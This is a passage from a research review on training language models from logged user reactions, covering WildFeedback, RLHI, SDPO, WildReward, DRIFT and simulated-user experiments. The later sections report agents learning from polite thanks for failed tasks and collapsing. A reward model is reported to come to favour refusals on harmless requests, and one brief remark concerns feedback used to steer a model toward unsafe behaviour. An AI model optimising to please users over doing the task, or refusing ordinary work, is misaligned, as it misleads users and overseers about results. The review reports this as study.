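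The 48% is harder to explain, because the scorer preferred the fresh answer about half the time even with the complaint available. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini could avoid most of the original faults without seeing the complaint. Or the weak original answer may have made its rewrite worse, since revising a poor draft can be harder than starting again. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the informed rewrite used both the complaint and the poor draft, while the fresh answer used neither.

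Complaints were also of little use for identifying the worst answers. When the scorer couldn't see the complaint, new answers won 86% of comparisons with the original LMSYS answers that users had complained about, and 88% of comparisons with randomly chosen originals.

Liu and colleagues next trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to 20,000 requests. They compared this with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which raised the probability of answers that had earned praise and lowered that of answers that had drawn complaints. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

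| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, marked good or bad by users' reactions | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
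| Informed rewrites | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral improved greatly when trained on any of GPT-4o-mini's answers, so much of its gain came from copying a stronger model. On MT-Bench, the informed rewrites were the best training data for both models. On WildBench, they were clearly worse than fresh answers, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M produced the same pattern on WildBench. On MT-Bench, informed rewrites from that dataset were better training data for Vicuna than fresh answers to random requests, but slightly worse for Mistral.

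One of Liu's explanations is that WildBench requests already describe in detail what the user wants. They average about 500 tokens, compared with 92 on MT-Bench. Informed rewrites train a model to guess at preferences that aren't in the request, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. In the packing example, the training data contains the original request and the list with thermal underwear, but not the message about Iceland, so the model may learn to suggest thermal underwear to people going to Spain.

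This is good evidence that training indiscriminately on the content of complaints can make a small model worse at detailed requests. It is weaker evidence that complaints contain little useful information, because a reward model or GPT-4 judged every comparison.

### The reply: blame the judges

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who also wrote the 2024 study, addressed that weakness in September 2026 in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints do improve answers but that judge models don't detect the improvement. They showed the original answer to both rewriters, so the two differed only in whether they saw the complaint.

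The first experiment used deliberately inserted errors, so the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. They started with 500 hard questions and answers from OpenAI's o3 model, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error. In one example, the error removes the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each error in the style of a hurried user. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and Qwen3-8B, a small one, then revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint. The second experiment used 1,000 real complaints from a collection of public conversation logs.

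A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision had addressed it. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column below covers only cases where the informed revision had fixed the problem and the uninformed one had not, so a reliable judge should nearly always choose the informed one.

| Complaints and reviser | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the only revision that fixed it |
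|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Inserted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In a smaller test with inserted errors, even a complaint as blunt as "Wrong" raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 90% and the small model's from 49% to 60%.

The judge could spot an inserted mistake when it was the only difference between two answers, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. It was less reliable when the answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without a complaint contained more style changes, and the judge seems to have chosen them for their more polished style and missed the correction in the other answer.

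Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models tend to miss the same errors when judging revisions as when writing them. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only the one written with the user's complaint was right. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without the complaint, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. If this holds generally, AI feedback is least reliable on the mistakes where a user's complaint would add the most.

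### Testing the reply

The evidence against judge models is strongest for the inserted errors. Human reviewers confirmed that 92% of a sample of the altered answers were wrong, and they mostly agreed with Gemini about which revisions had fixed the problem (kappa 0.81). The judge preferred the uncorrected answer in 39% of the 205 cases where only the large model's informed revision succeeded. A developer who relies on such a judge to decide whether complaints are worth using could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

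But the complaints in that experiment came from the model that had planted the errors, so they were always justified. Real users are sometimes mistaken, and a revision made in response to a real complaint counted as a success if it addressed what the user had said. If a user said a correct date was wrong, changing the date could count as a success. The comparison also favours the informed reviser, since it had read the complaint that Gemini would use to grade it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the measure as only an approximation for real complaints, partly because a complaint like "that's incorrect" gives the grader nothing to check the new answer against.

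Human checks support this caution. On 63 revisions made after real complaints, the kappa between the human and Gemini was only 0.24. If each called 70% of revisions successful, they would agree on 58% by chance, 68% with a kappa of 0.24, and 92% with a kappa of 0.81.

This matters most for the 34% in the table. Gemini's verdicts determined which real cases belonged in that group, so if many of those verdicts were wrong, some of the judge's apparent errors were sensible choices. The gains from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% are large enough that complaints probably helped with real conversations, but the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

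The results also apply to only some complaints. Before the second experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove complaints that wouldn't improve the answer for other people asking the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions.

Jin and colleagues count about 27 retries with feedback per 100 user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. If 47.9% of those apply to everyone, this filter leaves about 13. Knowing the complaint would then fix roughly two to four answers that the model couldn't have fixed alone. That is a small number per 100 messages, but a service with millions of users would still collect many such corrections.

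The filter may also explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues kept the complaints about Iceland and vegan pasta. A rewrite that follows such a complaint can be better for the person who made it and still be a bad example for everyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could then be right that complaints help to repair an answer, and Liu and colleagues could be right that the repaired answer isn't always a good training example.

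Biased judging doesn't account for everything Liu and colleagues found. It fits the 19% well, because their scorer hadn't seen the complaint, but showing the scorer the complaint only brought the informed rewrites up to 48%. The training results are also hard to explain this way. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and gave the informed rewrites the highest scores on one and poor scores on the other, whereas a general bias against corrections would have lowered both. The reply involved no training, so its prediction that the benefits would carry over hasn't been tested.

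A better test would be to train one model on filtered complaints and another on fresh answers, then have people compare the results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small version of the human comparison and found it very hard, because the answers were long and often required specialist knowledge to judge. The users who complained would know best which answer they had wanted, but both logs are anonymous, so nobody can ask them.

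## Training experiments on logged conversations

Liu and colleagues trained small models on answers rewritten in response to complaints, with mixed results. Other researchers have tried more elaborate ways of training on WildChat. Their methods differ in how they turn a user's reaction into a training signal and in how much they rely on reward models and stronger language models.

Most of these experiments use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed reference model. Unless stated otherwise, the AlpacaEval figures here are length-controlled win rates, meaning the share of comparisons the model wins after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers.

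### Better answers written by a stronger model

To learn from a response that drew a complaint, DPO needs a better response to pair with it. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write the better response. GPT-4 first searched WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and found at least one sign in about 12.8% of the conversations. It then summarised what each user wanted and answered the request again with that summary as an instruction. The new answer became the preferred response, and the original became the rejected one. In a second version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both responses and received the summary only when writing the preferred one.

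Training on about 20,000 of WildFeedback's GPT-4 pairs raised Llama 3's AlpacaEval win rate from 22.9% to 34.2%. Shi and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on answers to 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset without user reactions. GPT-4 wrote two answers to each prompt and picked the better one. Training on these pairs raised the win rate to 32.2%. Across three models and both versions of the data, WildFeedback's advantage over UltraFeedback ranged from −1.2 to 4.3 points. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on users' reactions. The rest could just as easily come from WildChat's more realistic requests as from users' complaints.

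Training on WildFeedback worked somewhat better on requests like those that had drawn complaints. On these requests, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback 45.5% of the time and the one trained on UltraFeedback 38.8% of the time. When GPT-4 had a checklist of what the user wanted, its preference for the WildFeedback model rose to 50.8%.

### Rewriting answers and ranking candidates

Jin and colleagues had the model improve its own answers instead of copying a stronger model's. They tested this approach, called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept users who had 3 to 100 conversations and gave meaningful feedback, and assigned each a persona of up to five points, such as a liking for statistics and concrete evidence.

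One version of RLHI learns from follow-ups:

1. GPT-4o picks out follow-ups in which the user tries again and indicates what should change.
2. Llama revises the earlier answer accordingly. Its instructions are to keep the answer about the same length unless the user wants more, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user objects.
3. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B reads the persona and scores both answers. Jin and colleagues discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original, and apply further filters to remove unclear requests.
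4. Llama trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, with the persona included in the prompt.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write the answers. Llama therefore revises answers the users never saw. One user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay complained, "i said 2000 + word", but the complaint was about ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's may already have been long enough.

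The other version of RLHI also works for requests that users didn't follow up on. Llama generates 64 candidate answers, and Athene-RM-8B scores them given the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates form a pair for DPO. Users' reactions affect this version only through the persona.

To test both versions, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a persona based on the user's earlier conversations and had it choose which answer that user might prefer, the trained model's or ChatGPT's original. For the results in the o3 column below, Llama's prompt also included a persona.

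| Training | o3 preferred it to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the follow-up | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites based on the follow-up | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Candidates ranked without the persona | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| Candidates ranked with the persona | 52.5% | 77.9% |

On the o3 test, about two-thirds of the gain from rewriting appeared even when Llama was not given the follow-up. Including the follow-up added 7.6 points on that test, but only half a point on AlpacaEval.

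Personas made almost no difference to the AlpacaEval score (77.9% against 77.0%), which is unsurprising because its questions come without a user history. The rise from 20.9% came from generating many candidate answers and training on those the reward model scored highest. Without the correction for length, personas raised the win rate from 73.3% to 83.4%, so the model trained with them probably wrote longer answers. That would fit WildChat, where 49.9% of users preferred expansive answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones.

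Ten people also judged 50 turns each. They preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time after rewriting and 74.0% after ranking, which supports o3's evaluation that the models had improved. But the participants didn't compare them with the versions trained without follow-ups or personas, so the study can't show that users' reactions caused the improvement.

In an ablation, the researchers removed the filtering by the reward model, and users' follow-ups were then of little use. On the user-based test, the gain from rewriting fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. (The full gain is 22.4 in the main results.) On AlpacaEval and a similar benchmark, the average gain fell from 17.7 points to 3.3. Jin and colleagues blame noise in the conversations, such as poor prompts, harmful feedback and follow-ups that contradict the original request. Replacing ChatGPT's answers with Llama's probably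 added more noise.

### Scoring the same answer twice

Kleine Buening and colleagues use neither a reward model nor a second answer. In their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the model calculates the probability of each token in an existing answer twice. The first time, it has only the conversation up to that answer. The second time, its prompt also contains the user's follow-up, with an instruction to use this "future user message" as guidance. The difference is the training signal:

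signal = log P(token | conversation, follow-up, earlier tokens) − log P(token | conversation, earlier tokens)

For example, a user might respond to the answer "YES, water is wet." with "I said YES or NO only." If the model gives the comma after YES a probability of 0.60 without the complaint in its context and 0.05 with it, the comma's signal is log(0.05) − log(0.60), or about −2.5. If the probability of YES rises from 0.70 to 0.90, its signal is about +0.25. Training then makes the comma much less probable and YES slightly more probable. A method that used only the fact that the answer was bad would make both less probable.

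These updates, averaged over the answers the model might give, move the predictions it makes without the follow-up towards those it makes after reading it. This is called self-distillation because distillation normally means training a model to match another model's predictions, and here the model is trained to match its own.

The signals often make intuitive sense. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, the method penalised the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just". When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero. A program therefore doesn't have to separate feedback from new requests beforehand.

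Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for SDPO. It assumes that users choose their next message by a formula like the one Jeon and colleagues use for human choices, and that the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of its answer given that message. The signal for a whole answer then equals, on average, the user's reward for it minus a correction term. They call these assumptions idealized, and the second fits complaints badly. By Bayes' rule, "I said YES or NO only" is evidence that the previous answer contained extra words, so it should make "YES, water is wet." more probable. SDPO presumably avoids this by prompting the model to follow the message rather than guess which answer provoked it. The evidence for SDPO is therefore mainly experimental.

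Qwen3-8B was trained on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which GPT-4 had selected for signs of feedback, and in a separate run on 14,000 random conversations from WildChat. Each set provided about 50,000 follow-ups.

| Benchmark | Before | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
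| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on selected conversations raised every score slightly, while training on random ones produced smaller gains and lowered the mathematics and coding score. If each AlpacaEval question counts as a win or loss, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the rise to 50.7 could easily be due to chance. Still, training on raw logs did no serious damage, whereas removing the filter from RLHI eliminated most of its gain.

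The largest improvement was in the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, although its mathematics and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Copying ChatGPT can't explain the improvement, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9 when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it to imitate ChatGPT's logged answers.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and also judged the results. It preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. Adapting the model worked at least as well as describing the user's taste in the prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to it.

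In another experiment, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as user and judge, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. But the simulated users gave unusually useful feedback, because they were told to comment only on whether each answer matched their preferences, and the judge ignored factual accuracy. Real users often give no useful feedback, and what they say may be wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that SDPO can't distinguish honest corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

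### A reward model fitted to satisfaction

SDPO learns only from answers that drew a reply. A reward model can score new answers too, including those to requests that no user has made. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, built one from WildChat. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, sort follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction. They then corrected some of the labels and dropped the neutral level, which left 186,000 answers with scores from 1 to 4:

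- 1: the user rejects the answer.
- 2: the user corrects an error or points out a missed instruction.
- 3: the user builds on the answer with interest or approval.
- 4: the user is clearly satisfied, for example "Thanks, this solves it."

A Bradley-Terry model normally learns from two answers to the same request, but each of these reactions concerns only one answer. WildReward instead learns to estimate the probability that an answer's score is above 1, above 2 and above 3. It adds the three probabilities to 1, so an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gets 2.6. This method uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart.

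Peng and colleagues corrected the labels in two ways before they dropped the neutral level and trained the model. They reclassified 12,310 neutral reactions as positive because the same user had reacted positively to a similar exchange within two turns. They also used gpt-oss-120b to look for users who had complained when a model rightly refused a harmful request, and corrected about 572 of the labels on these complaints.

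Those 572 labels were only 0.3% of the data, but correcting them greatly changed the smaller version of WildReward, which has 4 billion parameters. It preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 28.5% of the time without the correction and 90.4% of the time with it. However, its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrected model favoured refusals too often, a problem that testing only harmful requests would have missed.

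The 8-billion-parameter version had mixed results on standard tests of reward models. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer may look more polished, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. It also led on a test of factual correctness (65.6% against 64.4%). But it trailed the best conventional models at predicting human preferences (62.5% against 64.6%) and on the widely used RewardBench (86.0% against 95.1%). Peng and colleagues suggest that the model resists superficial polish because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

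WildReward was also more accurate when it was more confident. On the half of the comparisons where its two scores differed most, it was right 87% of the time, compared with just under 80% overall. A developer using hybrid routing could send the other half to people.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts. Llama generated eight answers to each prompt, and the answers WildReward scored highest and lowest formed a DPO pair. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, and its AlpacaEval score from 33.1 to 41.3. With ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, the same procedure reached 60.4 and 37.9. But ArmoRM was one of the weaker models on RM-Bench, so a stronger baseline might have matched WildReward's results.

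When Llama instead wrote all its answers before training began, the average was only 58.6. This is a good argument for turning reactions into a reward model, because although the reactions came from old conversations, the reward model could keep scoring Llama's new answers as Llama changed.

Logs also draw on far more people than most annotation projects. Peng and colleagues got better reward models from the same amount of data when the reactions came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues found that rewrites based on conversations with 1,268 users worked better than a similar amount of data from ten users.

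### Complaints as a source of bad answers

Users complain far more than they praise, so *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs real evidence only of bad answers. The answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected response. The current model writes the preferred response after reading the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. After one pass of DPO, the updated model writes new preferred responses and the process repeats.

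Keeping the real answer as the rejected response is meant to prevent a common problem in self-training. If a model writes both answers in every pair, they tend to become more alike as it improves, so raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other has less effect. DPO updates also shrink in proportion to 1 / (1 + exp(m)), where m is how strongly the model already favours the preferred answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.02 at m = 4.

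Wang and colleagues prove that DRIFT's expected training signal stays above zero as long as enough pairs have a small m and their two answers push the model in different directions. But each round trains the model to avoid the same rejected answers, which should increase m. The proof assumes that enough pairs have a small m and doesn't show that this will still be true after many rounds. The experiments ran for only two.

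The experiments trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on 491 pairs in which a user had complained about one answer and accepted the next, then with two rounds of DRIFT on 11,000 complaints. On WildBench, a set of challenging requests from real users, the smaller model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and the larger from 55.1 to 58.3. The paper's abstract gives the smaller model's 3-point rise as 6.23%, which is the relative increase. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model gained 3.0 points, but 2.3 of them came from training on the 491 pairs, before DRIFT.

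When the models wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers, two rounds of training on the full data lowered their WildBench scores to 46.2 and 51.4. Real rejected answers therefore seem to help, though not on every test. With only about 4,000 examples, the larger model scored higher on AlpacaEval when it wrote both answers (47.3) than with DRIFT (43.5).

The rejected answers may not have to come from dissatisfied users. Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, where other language models wrote the rejected answers and GPT-4 rated them. The smaller model scored 50.3 on WildBench, slightly worse than with real complaints, and the larger one scored 59.3, slightly better. Perhaps a model mainly benefits from contrasting its own answers with weaker ones from another model. Using randomly chosen ChatGPT answers from WildChat as the rejected ones would help test this.

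### Preferences about timing in speech

Spoken conversation involves preferences that don't arise in text chats, such as when the system should start talking. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* describes training Moshi, a voice chatbot that can listen and speak at the same time, on its conversations with users. An AI judge, rather than the users, identified poor replies and proposed better ones, which produced over 150,000 preference pairs about both content and timing. Training on these pairs made the chatbot more factual, safer and better at fitting its replies to the conversation. People who evaluated whole conversations also found improvements.

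### Comparing the gains

The last column below gives the score from the closest comparison that did not use the same evidence from users. For WildReward, that is training with ArmoRM. For DRIFT, it is the same method on UltraFeedback.

| Method and model | Evidence from users | Models or labels relied on | Test | Before → after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback, Llama 3 | Complaints | GPT-4 to find complaints and write answers | AlpacaEval | 22.9 → 34.2 | 32.2 |
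| RLHI rewriting, Llama 3.1 | Follow-ups | GPT-4o to label messages, Athene-RM-8B to filter pairs | o3 in the user's place | 31.3 → 54.9 | 47.3 |
| RLHI ranking, Llama 3.1 | Personas | Athene-RM-8B to rank answers | AlpacaEval | 20.9 → 77.9 | 77.0 |
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B | Follow-ups | GPT-4 to select conversations | AlpacaEval | 49.3 → 51.9 | None |
| WildReward, Llama 3.1 | Levels of satisfaction | gpt-oss-120b to grade reactions | AlpacaEval | 33.1 → 41.3 | 37.9 |
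| DRIFT, Qwen2.5-7B | Complaints | GPT-4 to find complaints, 491 starting pairs | WildBench | 48.7 → 51.7 | 50.3 |
| Spoken dialogue, Moshi | Conversations | AI judge to write and choose answers | Automatic and human evaluation | More factual and safer | None |

Gains can't be compared across rows because the starting models and judges differ. Within each row that has a comparison score, more than half of the gain didn't require the evidence from users. That share was highest for RLHI's ranking version, at 98%.

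The result is still encouraging for WildReward, because ArmoRM learned from preference pairs, and matching or beating it suggests that user reactions can replace labels. In RLHI's ranking version, the same reward model accounted for nearly all of the effect, with or without personas. The figures may also understate what users contributed, since judge models tend to miss the corrections that users ask for.

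### The annotation these methods still rely on

All the text experiments started with models that could already follow instructions. Llama 3, for example, had gone through six rounds of training on newly bought preference data. SDPO depends on this ability most directly, because the model has to understand a user's complaint to teach itself from it.

Using a reward model brings in more labels. RLHI filters and ranks its data with Athene-RM-8B, which Peng and colleagues list among reward models that typically learn from large sets of preference pairs. The search for complaints also relies on some labels. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 looked for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction that had been drawn from conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. DRIFT and the main SDPO experiment also use WildFeedback's data.

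WildReward uses no human-labelled preference pairs, but some of its scores may reflect gpt-oss-120b's own ratings of the answers instead of users' reactions. When a user's follow-up was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to assess the answer directly, marking a good one as positive and giving a poor one the lowest score. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Positive reactions are surprisingly common in the final data, given that negative reactions outnumbered them by 17 to 1 in an initial sample. Adding 12,310 positive labels increased their number by 29%, which implies a total of about 55,000, or nearly a third of the dataset. A broader definition of positive reactions explains some of the difference, and the model's judgements may explain more.

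Jin and colleagues' reasoning experiment depends more openly on annotation. They could not find a public log of people working through hard problems with a chatbot, so they took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and simulated users who pointed out the first faulty step. The simulated users relied on human annotators, who had already marked that step. A typical comment was "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on rewritten solutions raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8.

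Using old labels in this way can still save a lot of money, because a developer can apply one reward model to millions of conversations without buying a new judgement for each. But the reward model can't recognise every error, which limits what the system can learn. RLHI discards any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, so when a user corrects an error that the model misses, RLHI may discard the pair even though the correction contains information that the old labels lacked.

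Of these methods, SDPO on random conversations uses the fewest extra components, since it has no feedback classifier or reward model. This version also had the smallest gains. A stricter test would start from a model with no preference training. Kleine Buening and colleagues came closest with a version of Olmo 3 trained on example answers but not yet on preference pairs. SDPO raised its AlpacaEval score from 34.3 to 35.2. The version of Olmo 3 that its developers had trained with DPO scored 50.4 before any SDPO.

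## Simulated users: learning over time and learning to please

The experiments on WildChat trained a model once, or for a few rounds, on completed conversations. A product that learns from its users would retrain repeatedly, and each version would influence the reactions that the next one learns from. Small errors could build up over months. Researchers can't observe this buildup in an old log, and an experiment on real people would be slow and might give some of them harmful advice.

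Researchers therefore often use programs to simulate users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea to early work on dialogue systems, which used simulators because reinforcement learning can need far more practice conversations than people could supply. Developers can also use simulators to improve an assistant before any real user tries it, as *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes. Simulators are useful for studying feedback mainly because the researcher knows what the simulated user wanted and can check whether the user got it, whatever the user said afterwards.

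### A shopping assistant that retrains every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small language models through 127 simulated runs, the longest lasting a year. All of them together took about 1,300 hours of computing. Most used Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a phone, in a simulated online shop called WebShop. A typical day went like this:

1. The model attempts 30 shopping requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. It searches and clicks until it buys something or has taken 15 steps.
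2. The simulated user reacts to each attempt, or stays silent.
3. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to learn from. Kongsilp calls these lessons.
4. At night, the model trains on the new lessons and some recent ones. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.
5. The next morning, the model takes an exam on 50 requests that it never practises. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests.

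The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never trained, with five runs of each. One of the self-assessment runs crashed.

| Judge | Evidence used | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 42 |
| Self-assessment | The model's own steps and purchase | 27 |
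| Self-assessment with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23 |
| No training | None | 14 |

Self-assessment worked well at first. After a week, those runs averaged 55, compared with 62 for runs judged by the true outcome. Their scores then declined, even when the model could read the user's words. When Kongsilp continued that version for a year, the average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. A run judged by the true outcome still scored 61 at the end of the year. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline either.

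The model mostly learned a very simple skill, pressing "Buy Now". Before training, it bought something on only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After two weeks of training judged by the true outcome, it bought something 99% of the time, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had stopped pressing the button. A subtler skill might improve or decay differently.

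### Thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp next tried using a separate model, the reader, to classify the user's reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear. The reader receives the request, the user's words and what the user did next, but not the purchase. The shopping model learns nothing from unclear reactions. The reader stays fixed during a run, so the shopping model can't gradually change the standard by which it is judged.

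The first version learned mainly from the satisfaction labels that Peng and colleagues had produced for WildReward. Kongsilp tested it with a simulated user who either stayed silent or used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. Four of the five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, and the fifth scored 6. The five runs averaged 40, compared with 16 for self-assessment with the user's words.

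Kongsilp then made the simulated user more lifelike. A program chose a behaviour based on the outcome and the user's personality, and Gemini wrote the message. When the model bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, sometimes politely. After the failed search for loafers, the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the reader, trained on labels from a larger model, gave this reaction its top score with 92% confidence.

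In three of the five runs with this reader, the model learned from between one and three such failures on the first night. Those runs scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The collapse probably sustained itself, because a model that no longer buys anything can only fail, and some of those failures will earn more thanks. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of lessons were failed attempts.

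In the third version, the reader first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, "I guess that'll do" and silence don't count. The reader then judges whether the verdict is good or bad, but only if it is clear. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints mistaken for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also cut the share of plain statements of acceptance recognised as approval from 70% to 59%. The recordings weren't an independent test, though, because Kongsilp built this version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the message about the loafers.

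Four of the five runs with the third reader scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs judged on the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning on the first night from a single exchange in which the user politely gave up. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, when they were no better than self-assessment.

Their lessons had stayed 90–98% correct, but there were only about two a day, compared with 20 or more for the true outcome. This scarcity is an obvious possible cause of the fading, but the first reader's runs had learned from at most seven lessons in two weeks and hadn't faded in that time. Running the true outcome with only two lessons a day would help show whether scarcity is the cause.

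A larger reader might still mistake polite dissatisfaction for approval. Kongsilp used Qwen3-32B, which is more than 50 times the size of the reader, to write and label difficult reactions for the reader's training. Qwen3-32B classified about half of its own politely unhappy and sarcastic messages as approval.

### How much the failed lessons explain

Across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam (rank correlation −0.81). A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the runs by share of failures gave the exact reverse of their ranking by score. Excluding the runs judged by the true outcome, which had no failed lessons and all scored at least 60, the correlation was −0.61.

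This is partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges. Bad lessons can make a model fail, but a model that is already failing also has mostly bad attempts to learn from. The first night is a cleaner comparison because all the runs started with about the same skill. Of the 20 runs that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and one, which never accepted a lesson, ended at 6.

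That is good evidence that early mistakes can ruin a run when lessons are few. It explains less about the slow decline under self-assessment, where the share of failures differed little between the better and worse runs. When any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model could try again, and a successful retry also produced a preference pair for DPO. This extra training could account for some of the gap.

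### Customers who can't see the result

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. For a harder test, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could see only the conversation. The agent served 30 airline and retail customers each day for 30 days, and the third reader chose its lessons from how each customer ended the conversation.

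The reader generally understood the customers, who were sincerely thanking the agent. But the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the reader accepted. One customer had asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, and thanked the agent warmly although it had not done so. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts trouble when people judge results they can't see, and reading reactions more accurately can't recover information the customer never had.

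The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed before and after the 30 days, averaged over three runs. The agents never practised telecom.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

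Thanked failures most clearly hurt the larger model's airline score. The telecom score fell even when every lesson was correct, so that drop has a different explanation. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, which the models found easier, and this may have narrowed their skills. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret, because one airline task is worth 5 points and each average covers only three runs.

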